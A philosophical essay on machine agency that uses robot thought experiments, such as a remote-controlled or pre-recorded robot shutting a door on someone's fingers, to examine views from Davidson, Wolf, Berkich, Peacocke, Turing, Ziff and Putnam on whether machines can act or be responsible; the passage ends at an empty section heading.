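# Robot thought experiments about the causes of behaviour, and what they show about machine agency

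## What is judged when a machine moves

The philosophy of action is the study of how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them. Some philosophers approach this question through robot cases, which are thought experiments about two machines that make exactly the same movement from different causes. For example, a person with a remote control moves one robot, and a recording moves the other. Philosophers have used robot cases to argue both that machines could be agents, meaning beings with the capacity to act, and that they could not.

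The puzzle behind these cases also arises for people. When I raise my arm, my arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of the raising once we take the upward movement away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a common reading of this question, on which some risings of an arm are actions and some are not, as when someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up. On this reading, the task is to find what the actions have in addition.

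Suppose a wheeled robot about as tall as a desk rolls across an office and pushes a door shut. Someone has a hand on the door frame, and the door crushes two fingers. A witness might ask three questions. Did the robot do anything, or did it only move, as a trolley rolls down a sloping floor? Did it act intentionally, for some purpose or reason of its own? Is it responsible for the injury, so that blaming it would be fitting, or did it only cause the injury?

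It is tempting to run these together, but put a person in the robot's place and the answers separate quickly.

Suppose a colleague shoves Anna from behind and her shoulder slams the door shut. She has not acted, although "Anna shut the door" is still a natural thing to say. Davidson (2001) makes the same point in *Essays on Actions and Events*. If you jiggle my hand and my coffee spills, it is not wrong to say that I spilled it, but the spilling is not my action. Davidson looked for a grammatical mark of agency and found none. So the sentence "the robot shut the door" is not evidence that the robot acted.

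Now suppose nobody shoves Anna, but she sneezes and the jerk of her body knocks the door shut. The cause is inside her this time, but she still has not done anything. Movement that starts inside the body is therefore not enough for action. This means a robot with its own motor and battery isn't necessarily doing something that a towed robot is not, though people are inclined to think it must be.

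A side effect gives a different pattern. Anna pushes the door shut to stop a draught, not knowing that a hand is in the gap. She shuts the door intentionally and also crushes the fingers, though not intentionally. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. On Davidson's account, the man does one thing that has several true descriptions, and he acts intentionally under only some of them. He is the agent because at least one description fits what he meant to do. Whether Anna is to blame is a separate question, which probably depends on whether she ought to have looked.

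A three-year-old who slams the door on her brother's hand because she wants him out of the room acts intentionally, but few people would hold her responsible as they would an adult. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, observes that philosophers rely on there being agents who act intentionally but fall short of moral responsibility. Her examples are children, sophisticated animals and adults under duress. A robot might also belong in that group, so showing that it meant to shut the door would not be enough to show that anyone should resent it.

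Philosophers disagree about how far the first two questions can be separated. On Davidson's view, every action is intentional under some description, so a robot that could do nothing intentionally could not act, even by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception and also describes a much less demanding notion, the "minimal agency" of Barandiaran and colleagues. They define an agent as a unified thing that regulates its interactions with its surroundings in line with a goal, a definition that includes bacteria. But they also require an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism, and they conclude that artificial systems so far lack even minimal agency.

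### Changing one cause at a time

Robot cases use a technique from ethics that Keeling describes in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. The technique is to compare two cases that differ in only one factor and see whether the verdict differs. *The Significance of Value Additivity* retells a famous pair from James Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and does nothing. Rachels argued that if neither man seems worse, the bare difference between killing and letting die carries no moral weight. In robot cases, the factor that varies is the cause of the movement, and the verdict answers one of the three questions about the door.

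If two robots make the same movement and only one of them acts, the movement alone does not determine whether something acts. One such pair is enough to show this, and it need not involve a robot. In the lecture notes *Philosophical Theories of Action*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, you trip and fall down a flight of stairs. Buster, who has noticed the sympathy you got, then expertly throws himself down them. His fall looks like another accident, but it is an action. The notes argue that no pattern in the positions of the joints or special coordination of the limbs is likely to distinguish actions from other movements.

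It is harder to show what a particular cause contributes, partly because nobody can simply remove the cause of a movement and keep the movement. Without the person holding the remote control, the robot stands still, so something else, perhaps a timer, has to make it push the door. The experiment then compares an operator with a timer. If the verdict changes, either the operator's absence or the timer's presence may explain it.

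Another possibility is that causes matter only in combination. Shelly Kagan objected that arguments like Rachels's rely on the unstated assumption that factors add up, each contributing the same amount wherever it occurs. Keeling gives a case in which they cannot. A bomb has a switch in London and a switch in Chicago, and it goes off only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and a villain is on the way to flip each one. We should panic if exactly one villain gets through. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the London villain gets through and −1 if not, and let *x*₂ do the same for Chicago. Suppose there are fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that make *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ negative whenever there is no cause for panic. If both villains get through, we need *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0. If neither does, we need −*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist, and the London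 villain has no fixed contribution that can be assessed separately from what happens in Chicago.

Keeling writes about reasons for doing things, not machines, but the lesson applies to machines too. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot acts intentionally only if it has a goal and nobody is overriding its controls. If two robots have no goals, and one is under remote control while the other is on a timer, neither acts intentionally. This doesn't show that remote control makes no difference, because it would prevent a robot that does have a goal from acting intentionally.

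A story is harder to interpret when it changes two causes at once. Susan Wolf imagined a perfect android that looks and behaves like a human being, although a programmer has fixed its choices and even its thoughts. Wolf concluded that we could not rationally feel gratitude or resentment towards it. But as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* points out, Wolf's programmer also stays connected to the android and adjusts its responses from moment to moment, which makes the programmer an operator. The android therefore differs from an ordinary person both because someone wrote its behaviour and because someone controls it now. A reader may agree with Wolf and still not know which difference supports her conclusion. The case can show at most that the two together are enough to make gratitude and resentment irrational.

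To pull them apart takes more androids, one that somebody steers but nobody has programmed, and one that somebody programmed and then left alone. Together with Wolf's android and the ordinary person, that makes four cases for two causes. Each further cause doubles the number, and ten would need 1,024. Nobody works through so many, so in practice philosophers make a judgement about which causes are likely to interact. (They also take their own verdicts on the cases more or less at face value, which some critics think is the bigger mistake.)

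### Descartes's machines

In an early robot case, from *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like human bodies and imitated human actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests to expose them. The first test was conversation. The machines might cry out that they were hurt when touched in a particular place, but they would never arrange words to reply to whatever people said in their presence. The second test was the range of things they could do. They might do many things as well as a person or better, but they would fail at others, and these failures would reveal that they acted not from knowledge but "from the disposition of their organs", that is, from the way their parts were arranged.

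Descartes defended the second test by arguing that reason is a universal instrument, usable on any occasion, whereas a bodily part needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could hold enough different parts to cope with everything that happens in a life. Being very good at one thing was therefore no evidence of a mind. A clock made only of wheels and weights keeps time more exactly than people can, but Descartes thought that if such feats were a sign of reason, whatever performed them should surpass us at everything else too.

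At the office door, he would contrast a robot that pushes because a spring and a cam drive its wheels with a person who pushes because she knows there is a draught. This contrast has held up better than his tests, because a programmable computer does not need a new arrangement of parts for every new action, and conversational programs now reply aptly to most of what people say to them. The tests relied on the assumption that a difference in causes would eventually show in behaviour, which later sceptics about machine minds have mostly stopped relying on. *Machine Intentions* describes their position as the view that sophisticated behaviour alone should never count as sufficient for a mind like ours. If they are right, anyone judging a machine has to look directly at what causes its behaviour.

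The contrast between acting from knowledge and acting from the disposition of one's organs may be a false choice, though. In a suitable machine, knowing that there is a draught may just be a certain arrangement of parts, and the robot would then push the door from both. Descartes could not accept this, because he held that a rational soul could never arise from matter and that God must create it separately. The dominant theory in the philosophy of action today leaves the possibility open.

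### Desires and beliefs as causes

Davidson set out the causal theory of action in 1963. In the theory's simple form, someone who does something for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (usually a desire, though a sense of duty or a passing whim will do) and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason, and holds that it causes the action. For example, Anna wants the draught to stop and believes that pushing the door will stop it. This desire and belief make sense of her arm's movement and also cause it.

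The theory requires a desire to produce the movement because a person can have a reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. Suppose now that Anna knows about the hand and dislikes its owner. She wants to stop the draught and she wants to hurt him, and either desire would make sense of the push, but she may have pushed only because of the draught. Much of our judgement of her depends on which desire she acted on, and fit can't settle this, since both desires fit the movement equally well. Davidson argues that the desire she acted on is the one that caused the push. This is a strong argument, and opponents of the theory still have to say what else "because" could mean here.

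A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was arguing against, held that causes and effects must be logically independent of each other. A desire to signal a turn is part of what makes raising an arm count as signalling, so on his view the desire cannot be a cause. The reply is that the logical connection lies in how we describe the events, and it does not prevent one from causing the other. For example, we call a burn sunburn only if the sun caused it.

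Most later versions add an intention to the simple form, between the desire and the movement. All of them must also add that the mental states cause the movement in the right way, because a desire can cause the wanted movement by accident. The theory does not cover responsibility; even the three-year-old at the door satisfies it in full. It does give us something definite to look for in a machine: states that function as a desire and a belief. Philosophers disagree about whether any robot has them. Some think it is enough that attributing desires to the robot predicts its behaviour well, while others require internal states that actually represent the door.

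The theory has four main rivals. Agent-causal theorists, such as Roderick Chisholm, hold that the agent itself, rather than an event in the agent, causes the action. Volitionists trace every action to an act of will that nothing causes. Teleological theorists say that to give someone's reason is to name the goal of her behaviour, and that this is not a causal explanation. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe hold that an agent's special practical knowledge of what she is doing makes her action intentional.

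The choice between these theories affects how much a robot case can prove. Cases that vary the causes of a movement suit someone who already thinks that causes determine whether it is an action. A teleological theorist can use most of the same cases, because changing the cause usually changes what the robot would have done in other circumstances, such as whether it would still have pushed the door if the window had been closed and there had been no draught. An agent-causal theorist has less use for them, because if agency is not a matter of events inside the machine, a complete description of those events may not settle whether the machine acted.

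### The order of the questions

Someone judging the robot at the door does best to start with causes outside it, because an early answer can make later questions pointless. If a person in the next room is driving the robot, asking what the robot wanted is of little use. Each question below has its own version of the push.

1. Is someone else steering the robot? A person watches through its camera and drives it at the door with a joystick.
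2. Did someone write the behaviour in advance? Nobody is at the controls, and the robot replays a run across the office that an engineer recorded last week.
3. Is the robot pursuing a goal? When a chair blocks its way to the open door, it finds a path round the chair and pushes the door from another angle.
4. Does what the robot represents explain what it does? It has learned to tell open doors from shut ones, and the internal state that stands for "open" sets off the push.
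5. Can a machine form an intention? In the morning the robot settles on shutting the door at noon, and it fits its other errands around that.
6. Did the intention cause the movement in the right way? The robot intends to shut the door, but forming the plan overloads a circuit, and the lurch that follows shuts the door by accident.
7. Are a designed machine's acts its own? An engineer who wants this particular person hurt builds a robot whose own goals and reasoning will lead it to push the door at just that moment.
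8. Can a designed machine be responsible? The robot understands what a door does to fingers, could have waited, and pushes anyway.
9. How far can we trust judgements about the cases? Two audiences hear about the same robot and the same push, but in one telling the hand is only bruised and in the other it loses a finger.
10. Do the tests work for AI agents built on language models? A program in which a language model chooses one command after another in pursuit of a task sends the robot to shut the door.

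## Whether someone else is steering the robot

Ben sits in the room next to the office with a joystick and a screen showing the view from the robot's camera. He steers the robot across the carpet and into the door, which crushes two of someone's fingers. Few people would doubt that Ben shut the door, using the robot much as he might have used a long pole. The robot supplied the power, but a car does too, and we don't say that a car drove itself into a wall when someone was steering it. The robot's part was mere movement, which happened to it or came from it without being something it did.

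Most of the remaining questions are about Ben. If he saw the hand and aimed for it, he crushed the fingers intentionally. If the robot's camera was too low to show him the door frame, he is like Anna, who intentionally shut the door because of a draught but did not intentionally shut it on the fingers. The robot could follow the same path at the same speed in both cases, and nobody could tell them apart by opening it up.

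Checking for an operator like Ben doesn't require a theory of the mind. Someone can cut the radio link and see whether the robot stops, or shout a warning and see whether it brakes. If it brakes only when Ben hears the warning, Ben is steering. This case is easy partly because nobody is tempted to think the robot has thoughts. A case in which the operator also controls the robot's thoughts is harder.

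### Wolf's robot

In *The Importance of Free Will*, Wolf (1981) imagined this deeper kind of control. The programmer of her perfect android sets its thoughts and choices "on a day-to-day or moment-to-moment basis". She compared the programmer and android to an author and a character, but thought a better comparison might be a magician who completely controls another human being's thoughts and body.

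Wolf was interested in people more than robots. She asked whether it would be rational to go on resenting and thanking people if we learned that something had determined everything they do. She used P. F. Strawson's distinction between reactive attitudes and the objective attitude, from his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. When we have reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment, we treat someone as a responsible person. If I resent you, I think that you wronged me and deserve blame for it. When we take the objective attitude, we see someone instead as a thing to deal with, or in Strawson's words, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained" (quoted in Bagnoli, 2021, *The objective stance and the boundary problem*).

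The objective attitude need not be calm. Sommers, in *The Objective Attitude*, points out that we can be furious when a tree falls on the house, but on reflection we don't resent the tree, or a dog that tracks mud indoors, or a computer that crashes. Strawson thought that we also take this attitude towards people: towards small children, and now and then towards ordinary adults when we need a rest from the strain of being involved with them. He also warned that the contrast between the objective attitude and involvement was crude.

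Wolf concluded that only the objective attitude towards her android would fit the facts. She allowed that the android might choose what it does, but said it makes those choices only because its programmer programmed it to. Thoughts that sound like reasons may come before its decisions, but it doesn't reason its way to those decisions as we do. It has no ultimate control over its values, its personality or its actions, and is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

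This verdict about responsibility leaves open whether the android acts, and even whether it acts intentionally, since Wolf is willing to say that it might choose. Sommers treats responsibility and agency very differently. He doubts that anyone ever deserves praise or blame, and he defends taking the objective attitude towards everybody, yet he accepts that people sometimes respond to reasons and can have desires about their own desires. Someone could therefore agree with Wolf that we should not resent the android and still think it shut the door on purpose.

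Wolf and Sommers also disagree about what we lose when we give up the reactive attitudes. Wolf thinks that without them we would still jail thieves and say thank you, but only to reinforce the behaviour we liked, and that we would choose friends roughly as we choose furniture. Sommers replies that we can take the objective attitude and still cherish a person's qualities, and that we can recoil from cruelty because of the suffering it causes, as we do when a tiger kills someone. If he is right, we can deny that a robot is responsible without having to treat it like furniture.

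### Resenting the operator

Don Berkich, on his page for Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, bases his objection on the claim that Wolf's programmer is really an operator. To supply fitting responses from moment to moment, the programmer needs to know what the android sees, hears and feels, so the android must send this information to the programmer and receive instructions back.

Engineers already build machines like this, called remotely operated vehicles, and use them on the ocean floor and inside nuclear reactors. The operator wears goggles fed by two cameras on the vehicle, so she sees its surroundings in depth, as if she were there. In Berkich's view, Wolf's android is a remotely operated vehicle in human shape, and its agency is the operator's agency. Resenting the android is therefore resenting the operator, which is appropriate because the operator is a person who may well deserve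 it.

Operators' experience gives this some support. Takayama (2011) writes in *Perspectives on agency* that people who work through remote-controlled robots incorporate the machines into their own sense of agency. This is evidence only about how it feels to operate a robot, but it is what we would expect if the robot's movements were the operator's actions.

Berkich then considers an operator with no other body, a brain in a vat that sees through the android's cameras, hears through its microphones and acts through its motors. If an ordinary operator used an android to commit a murder, it would be silly to lock up the android and let the operator go. If the operator were the brain in the vat, it would be just as silly to lock up the vat and leave the android walking about. Berkich takes this to confirm that the android inherits all its agency from whoever operates it.

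When Ben drives the robot, he is using a machine separate from himself. In the vat case, where a brain drives the android, it seems more natural to say that the android is the brain's body. "The android shut the door" then means nearly the same as "Anna shut the door", because Anna also has a brain that moves the rest of her. So whether the machine acts may depend on whether we count the controller as part of it.

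None of this refutes Wolf on the main point, because Berkich agrees with her that the android is not a responsible agent in its own right. Wolf says that it is a vehicle for someone else's plans, and Berkich says that it has no agency except its operator's. They disagree about what we are doing when we shout at it. Wolf can easily answer that shouting into a telephone is a way of shouting at the caller, and nobody concludes from this that telephones deserve it. A witness who resents the robot because she believes that it hates her is mistaken, and when she finds Ben next door she will resent him instead.

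Berkich's reply also covers only some of the cases Wolf described. A remotely operated vehicle has no thoughts for anyone to control. Berkich suggests a puppet as the clearest comparison, but Wolf preferred the magician, whose victim has thoughts. Suppose a magician makes Anna want to hurt the man at the door, makes her believe that a push will do it, and lets the desire and belief move her arm. It would be strange to say that resenting Anna is the same as resenting the magician. She looks more like a second victim. She also acted, on the simple form of the causal theory of action, which requires only that her desire and belief caused the movement.

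So the reply is right about a robot with no mind of its own, where there is one agent and we only have to find him. If the robot has a mind and someone else is writing its contents, there may be two agents, and the objection doesn't tell us what to think about the one in the doorway. (Something similar happens when a human helper carries out another person's intention, except that the helper can refuse.)

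### A robot left alone

Wolf might answer that the constant supervision was never essential, so Berkich considers an android that someone programs once and then leaves alone, and offers Wolf a dilemma. If people cannot tell the android's behaviour from a human being's, it could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Whatever makes us think that we are responsible would then be equally true of the android, and there would be no reason to take the objective attitude towards it. If people can tell the difference, Wolf's conclusion is plausible, but only because the android falls short of us.

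The problem is the claim that whatever makes us think we are responsible would also be true of the android. Wolf withheld resentment because of where the android's choices came from, which its behaviour doesn't reveal. A reader who shares her worry will say that we think we are responsible partly because we believe nobody wrote our choices for us. Some philosophers also doubt that behaviour can even show that a machine thinks. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet only one be intelligent, because of how each produces its responses.

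The other half of the dilemma is weak too, because a robot that can't pass for human could still be responsible for what it does. It might talk oddly or never get a joke, yet understand perfectly well that shutting a door on someone's fingers will hurt them.

Berkich goes on to draw a more general argument out of the case. If something is an agent, it is not rational to take the objective attitude towards it; it is rational to take that attitude towards machines; so machines are not agents. He notes that this shows only that machines are not agents now, since future ones might be different. But if "agent" means anything that acts, the opening premise looks false. Strawson's own example of small children counts against it, because a three-year-old acts intentionally and we often take the objective attitude towards her. The premise is believable if "agent" means a responsible agent, and then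 the conclusion leaves open whether machines act. (Berkich has a separate argument, that a designed machine only ever has its designer's agency, which would rule out even the android that passes for human.)

### Where the control is and what kind it is

A case in Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) might lead a reader to think that Ben's robot fails to act because the source of its movements is in another room. In Peacocke's case, a computer on Mars uses radio to control a body that looks like an ordinary human being. The computer holds an enormous but finite list of conditional statements about what a typical person would do, given a certain history and current sensory stimulation. By following the list, it makes the body behave just as a person would. Peacocke used the case against the view that behaving like someone with beliefs and desires is enough for having them.

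Most people share his reaction that the body is a kind of marionette. But it differs from a person in two ways, since its controller is far away and is also a list. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes an operation that lets us consider the distance on its own. Surgeons remove your brain and keep it alive in a vat. Wherever they cut a nerve, they fit a wireless device to each end, so that every connection works as before. You would presumably go on seeing, wanting and walking about. If you pushed a door shut, you would have shut it, even with your brain in another building.

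Now the surgeons disconnect the brain and link the wireless devices in your body to a computer that looks up each response in a gigantic set of spreadsheets. The distance is the same and so are the radio links, and your body moves exactly as it would have moved before. Many people's verdict changes at this point, and the change can't be due to distance. Putting the computer inside the skull doesn't seem to change the verdict back, either. Moving the controller makes no difference with the brain and none with the spreadsheets, so place looks irrelevant and the kind of controller looks as if it matters. (Place would matter in practice. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, and Peacocke's marionette would walk into a good many doors.)

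Pelczar himself rejects the second verdict. He thinks that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as your brain's has the same beliefs and desires as you, whatever happens in between. Whether behaviour that comes from a table can belong to a thinker is a question about writing behaviour in advance, and it arises whether or not anyone is steering. What the two operations show about steering is only that a long radio link doesn't prevent agency.

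They also expose a limit to Berkich's reply, because control from outside doesn't guarantee that there is an agent outside. Resentment of Ben's robot can be redirected to Ben, who is at the other end of the link. Resentment of a body with its brain in a vat can be redirected to the brain, or to the person whose brain it is. But behind Peacocke's marionette there is only a list in a computer on Mars. Somebody may have built the computer, and may be to blame for that, but if the list is as mindless as Peacocke supposed, nobody is choosing what the body does next.

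Wolf's programmer intervenes at every moment, but Pelczar gives a reason to doubt that constant intervention is enough by itself to stop the android's thoughts from being its own. He imagines that his brain has no power to move from one state to the next, and that a demon pushes it each time. The demon chooses the next state according to the brain's earlier states and its current sensory input. Many early modern philosophers thought that God did this for everything in the world. Pelczar says they may have been wrong, but they were not contradicting themselves when they also believed that they had beliefs.

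The demon intervenes as often as Wolf's programmer does, but it always moves the brain in the direction its own states were leading. If the android sees the hand and wants not to hurt anyone, the demon helps it stop. Wolf's programmer can make it push anyway, and can rewrite the desire so that the push seems to make sense. I think the threat to the android's agency depends more on whether its own states make a difference to what happens next than on how often someone interferes.

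*Minds and Material Composition* describes a case that removes this difference. A master computer fires each neuron in a group separately, through its own control filament, so that the neurons show the right activity although no signal passes between them. If the computer's commands also don't depend on what the neurons have just done, a desire in such a brain comes before what follows without producing it, like a frame in a film. A defender of the causal theory should then deny that the desire moved anything, and so deny that the push was an action.

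### When the operator only picks the destination

Real operators often control much less than Ben does. Suppose he clicks on the door on a floor plan, and the robot works out its route, speed and moment of contact. Ben wanted the door shut and got the robot to shut it, but the injury depended on the speed and timing, which he left to the robot.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) discusses two crashes in 2016 that show how differently people can assign responsibility for what an automated car does. In February, a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, and Google said it clearly bore some responsibility. In May, a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a truck, and the collision killed the man in the car. Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible. Both companies promised to improve their equipment, so Tesla more or less admitted that its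 product had helped to cause the crash while denying blame.

Some philosophers attribute most of the agency to the machine. Mark Coeckelbergh wrote that we can assume all agency passes to the machine when someone uses an automated car. Robert Sparrow argued that nobody may be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because its programmers cannot fully predict its actions, its commander's orders do not fully determine them, and the weapon itself cannot suffer punishment.

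Nyholm thinks this exaggerates how independent the machines are. He accepts that automated cars and military robots exercise fairly sophisticated agency, but he calls it supervised and deferential. The machines pursue goals within rules, in a limited domain, under an authority that can stop them or take over. He therefore treats driver and car as collaborators of unequal rank. He also denies that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. If you knowingly switch on a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, you can't defend yourself by saying you had no idea what it would do.

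That is a good answer to an operator who says "I didn't choose the route", but it is less help in deciding whether the robot did anything. When a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go, the driver decides the rest, and taking a corner too fast is the driver's doing. Something in the robot also settles whatever Ben leaves open, but it might be a rule as simple as "turn left at walls". Whether the robot is acting when this happens depends on what is inside it, and knowing how much Ben controls doesn't tell us that.

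Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would object to dividing the push between Ben and the robot at all. They contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. On a view like theirs, Ben and the robot may have shut the door as a pair. This is fairly attractive when the two are constantly adjusting to each other, but someone who wants to prevent the next injury will still need to know whether to retrain Ben or slow down the robot.

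Responsibility is even harder to assign when someone can stop the robot. Suppose Ben has a stop button and is supposed to watch. If he sees the hand and does nothing, we can blame him for letting it happen, though he never chose the speed or the moment. If the robot has crossed the office safely ten thousand times, it is less clear that we can expect him to still be watching. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin make this point about automated cars, arguing that crashes will be so rare that it would be unfair to require people to stay alert enough to prevent them.

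If Ben clicks on the door and goes home, he can no longer respond to what the camera shows, and his control over the push ends before the robot sets off. He is then in much the same position as an engineer who recorded the whole run last week.

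## Whether the behaviour was written in advance

One evening last week, when the office was empty, an engineer drove the robot across the carpet and into the door while its computer recorded every command to the wheels. This morning, with nobody driving, a timer starts a replay of those commands. The robot makes the same run, pushes the door shut and crushes two of someone's fingers.

A few simple tests would show that the robot is replaying every wheel movement from last week's run. If someone puts a chair in its way, it drives into the chair. If the door is already shut, the robot presses against it for exactly as long as it did last week. Shouting or taking the hand away doesn't change what it does.

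Most people would call this push mere movement and ask about the engineer. She acted when she set the timer, much as a person who leaves a trap in a wood injures whoever steps on it a week later. Whether we should blame her depends on what she could have expected to be in the doorway at that hour.

That someone else fixed the robot's movements beforehand can't alone show that it isn't acting. A pianist playing a late Schubert sonata makes movements that Schubert largely fixed in 1828, and she is certainly acting. But she also sat down because she wanted to play, and she would pull her hands away if the lid began to fall. The robot has no such desires or responses. So we might deny that it acts because someone else wrote its movements, or because it does nothing except carry them out. It isn't always clear which of these reasons an argument about programmed machines relies on.

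### Lovelace's objection and Turing's learning machine

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. In the office, this would mean that the robot shut the door only because someone told it to. (Even Lovelace's engine was more than a recording, because her instructions for one calculation made it take different courses depending on whether an intermediate result was zero.)

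One of Turing's (1950) weaker replies was that machines often surprised him. He thought people overlooked this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. But an engineer who had forgotten about the timer would also be surprised when the robot set off for the door. Surprise shows only that the onlooker failed to work something out, and a program can leave a great deal to work out even if a person wrote every line of it. For example, Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a number they had not tried.

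Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new with a question: who can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching? This is a fair reply to a critic who thinks originality must come from nowhere, since people probably don't meet that standard either.

Turing's best reply was that we needn't tell a machine everything it will do. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. In a simple version, a punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever it did just before, and a reward signal makes it more likely to repeat it. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside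 it.

The idea of a machine that learns can sound paradoxical, because its rules should already describe how it will react to anything that happens to it, so it's hard to see how they could change. Turing agreed that those rules stay fixed, but said that learning changes other, more limited rules that hold only temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws come and go under it.

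Suppose the engineer gives the door robot a fixed rule for learning from rewards and punishments. After a month of training, it pushes any door that is more than half open. The engineer wrote the learning rule but not the rule about half-open doors, which she might not be able to find if she opened the robot up. The robot still does only what her program makes it do, but it's no longer true that she told it to push this door. Lovelace's objection gives us reason to attribute the push to the engineer instead of the robot only if she did tell it to. A critic can still say that learned behaviour belongs to whoever did the training, but would need a separate argument for that.

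### Ziff on robots and their makers

In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that a robot's behaviour is evidence about the people who made it. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), an essay that defends him, quotes his remark that a robot's behaviour depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". Someone could build a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather, or one that cries out in pain when gently stroked. If the maker could have made the robot cry out in response to anything, the cry is no evidence that the robot is in pain. Ziff concluded that there are psychological truths about the makers of robots but none about robots. He also said that robots may take things without literally borrowing them, and voice apologies without making any.

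Suppose the door robot backs away from the crushed fingers and a loudspeaker says "I'm so sorry". Ziff seems right that the words are evidence, at most, of the engineer's politeness, since she could just as easily have chosen a cheer.

His argument is weaker when the maker can't choose each response separately. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, considered a related argument from Kurt Baier, who said that if a robot acts pleased whenever some part of it jangles, we could easily reprogram it to act as if the jangling hurt. Putnam answered that this may be easy for a state at the edge of the system, but impossible for a highly structured state of the whole brain.

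The same answer works for the feather. An engineer needs only a line of code to make a robot groan after lifting one. It's much harder to make a robot that consistently slows down when it is tired, chooses lighter loads, and puts off errands until it has recharged. She would have to build something that tracks how much energy the robot has left, and then a feather wouldn't tire the robot unless something were malfunctioning. A response depends less on anyone's whim the more it is connected to everything else the robot does.

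Ziff also argued that only living things can literally have feelings, and that robots are not alive. He meant this as a point about what the words mean. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, observes that Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, so progress in AI alone can't refute it. Putnam reports an example Ziff used in conversation. If something grows in your garden like a flower, but you take it apart and find gears and tiny furnaces, you will call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant.

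Putnam replied that plants don't do much, so we naturally judge them by their structure, whereas with animals and people, how their behaviour is organised matters far more. He also imagined two androids with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft stuff and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account, the meaning of "alive" might oblige us to call only the soft one conscious, but Putnam, as a speaker of English, felt no such obligation. Ziff's argument doesn't depend on programming, because a robot that nobody had programmed would be no more alive.

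*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* gives Ziff a fallback argument that does concern programming. The paper accepts that robots can learn, for example by trying out ways of walking on rough ground and keeping the ones that work, but holds that the purposes behind this still belong to the living people who designed the machine. The objection is now that someone chose what the robot's movements are for, rather than the movements themselves, so it would apply equally to a robot whose designer had not predicted any of its steps.

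### Records and reprogramming

Putnam discussed two more arguments, which he didn't attribute to Ziff, about whether a robot could be conscious. His example was Oscar, a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as human beings, whatever its parts are made of. The arguments also concern action, because they are meant to show that nothing a robot does is really its own.

According to the first argument, a robot plays its behaviour as a phonograph record plays music. If we laugh at a robot's joke, we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam accepted this for a robot whose brain was a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. But he pointed out that such a robot could never learn anything its programmer didn't know, so it wouldn't be like Oscar. He then imagined a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn baby, grows up among people and eventually invents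 a joke. Its programmer would have invented a system that could one day produce jokes without inventing that particular joke.

The comparison with a phonograph record therefore fails for robots that learn, but it still holds for the robot on the timer. Putnam also mentioned that the programmer generally couldn't predict what Oscar would do. His reply is better without this point, since Turing's number program was hard to predict even though it had learned nothing. The reply should rest on the fact that nobody had thought of the joke before Oscar did.

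The other argument is that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it at any time to do the reverse of what it did before, and that a human being reprogrammed in this way would be a kind of monster. Putnam replied with the case of a criminal whom a brain operation turns into a good citizen. If the man can still learn and develop, and perhaps even become a criminal again, the surgeon hasn't created a monster. And since the robot Oscar has the same psychology as we do, he can be reprogrammed only as far as we can.

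Putnam's reply succeeds against the claim that a robot has no character merely because someone could reprogram it. If the engineer could have rewritten the door robot on Monday but left it alone, it still has the same dispositions on Tuesday. The reply doesn't help a robot that someone actually rewrites before every push to get the result she wants. She is steering it, only more slowly than Ben does with his joystick. Ordinary robots fall between these extremes, and they are much easier to change than Oscar. That is a reason not to count on them behaving the same way next week, but it doesn't determine who shut the door today.

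Putnam's deeper objection was that these arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers chose their behaviour in advance, and we could conceivably discover the same about ourselves. If superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we say, the arguments would prove that we are not conscious, which is absurd.

This is convincing if the creators only foresaw what we would say. A friend who knows Anna well may foresee that she will push the door shut when she feels a draught, but the friend's foresight doesn't move Anna's arm. It's less convincing if the creators wrote out all our remarks and stored them in our heads, with nothing else going on in there. That would be a much stranger discovery, and it's harder to say what to conclude from it.

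### A reply for everything

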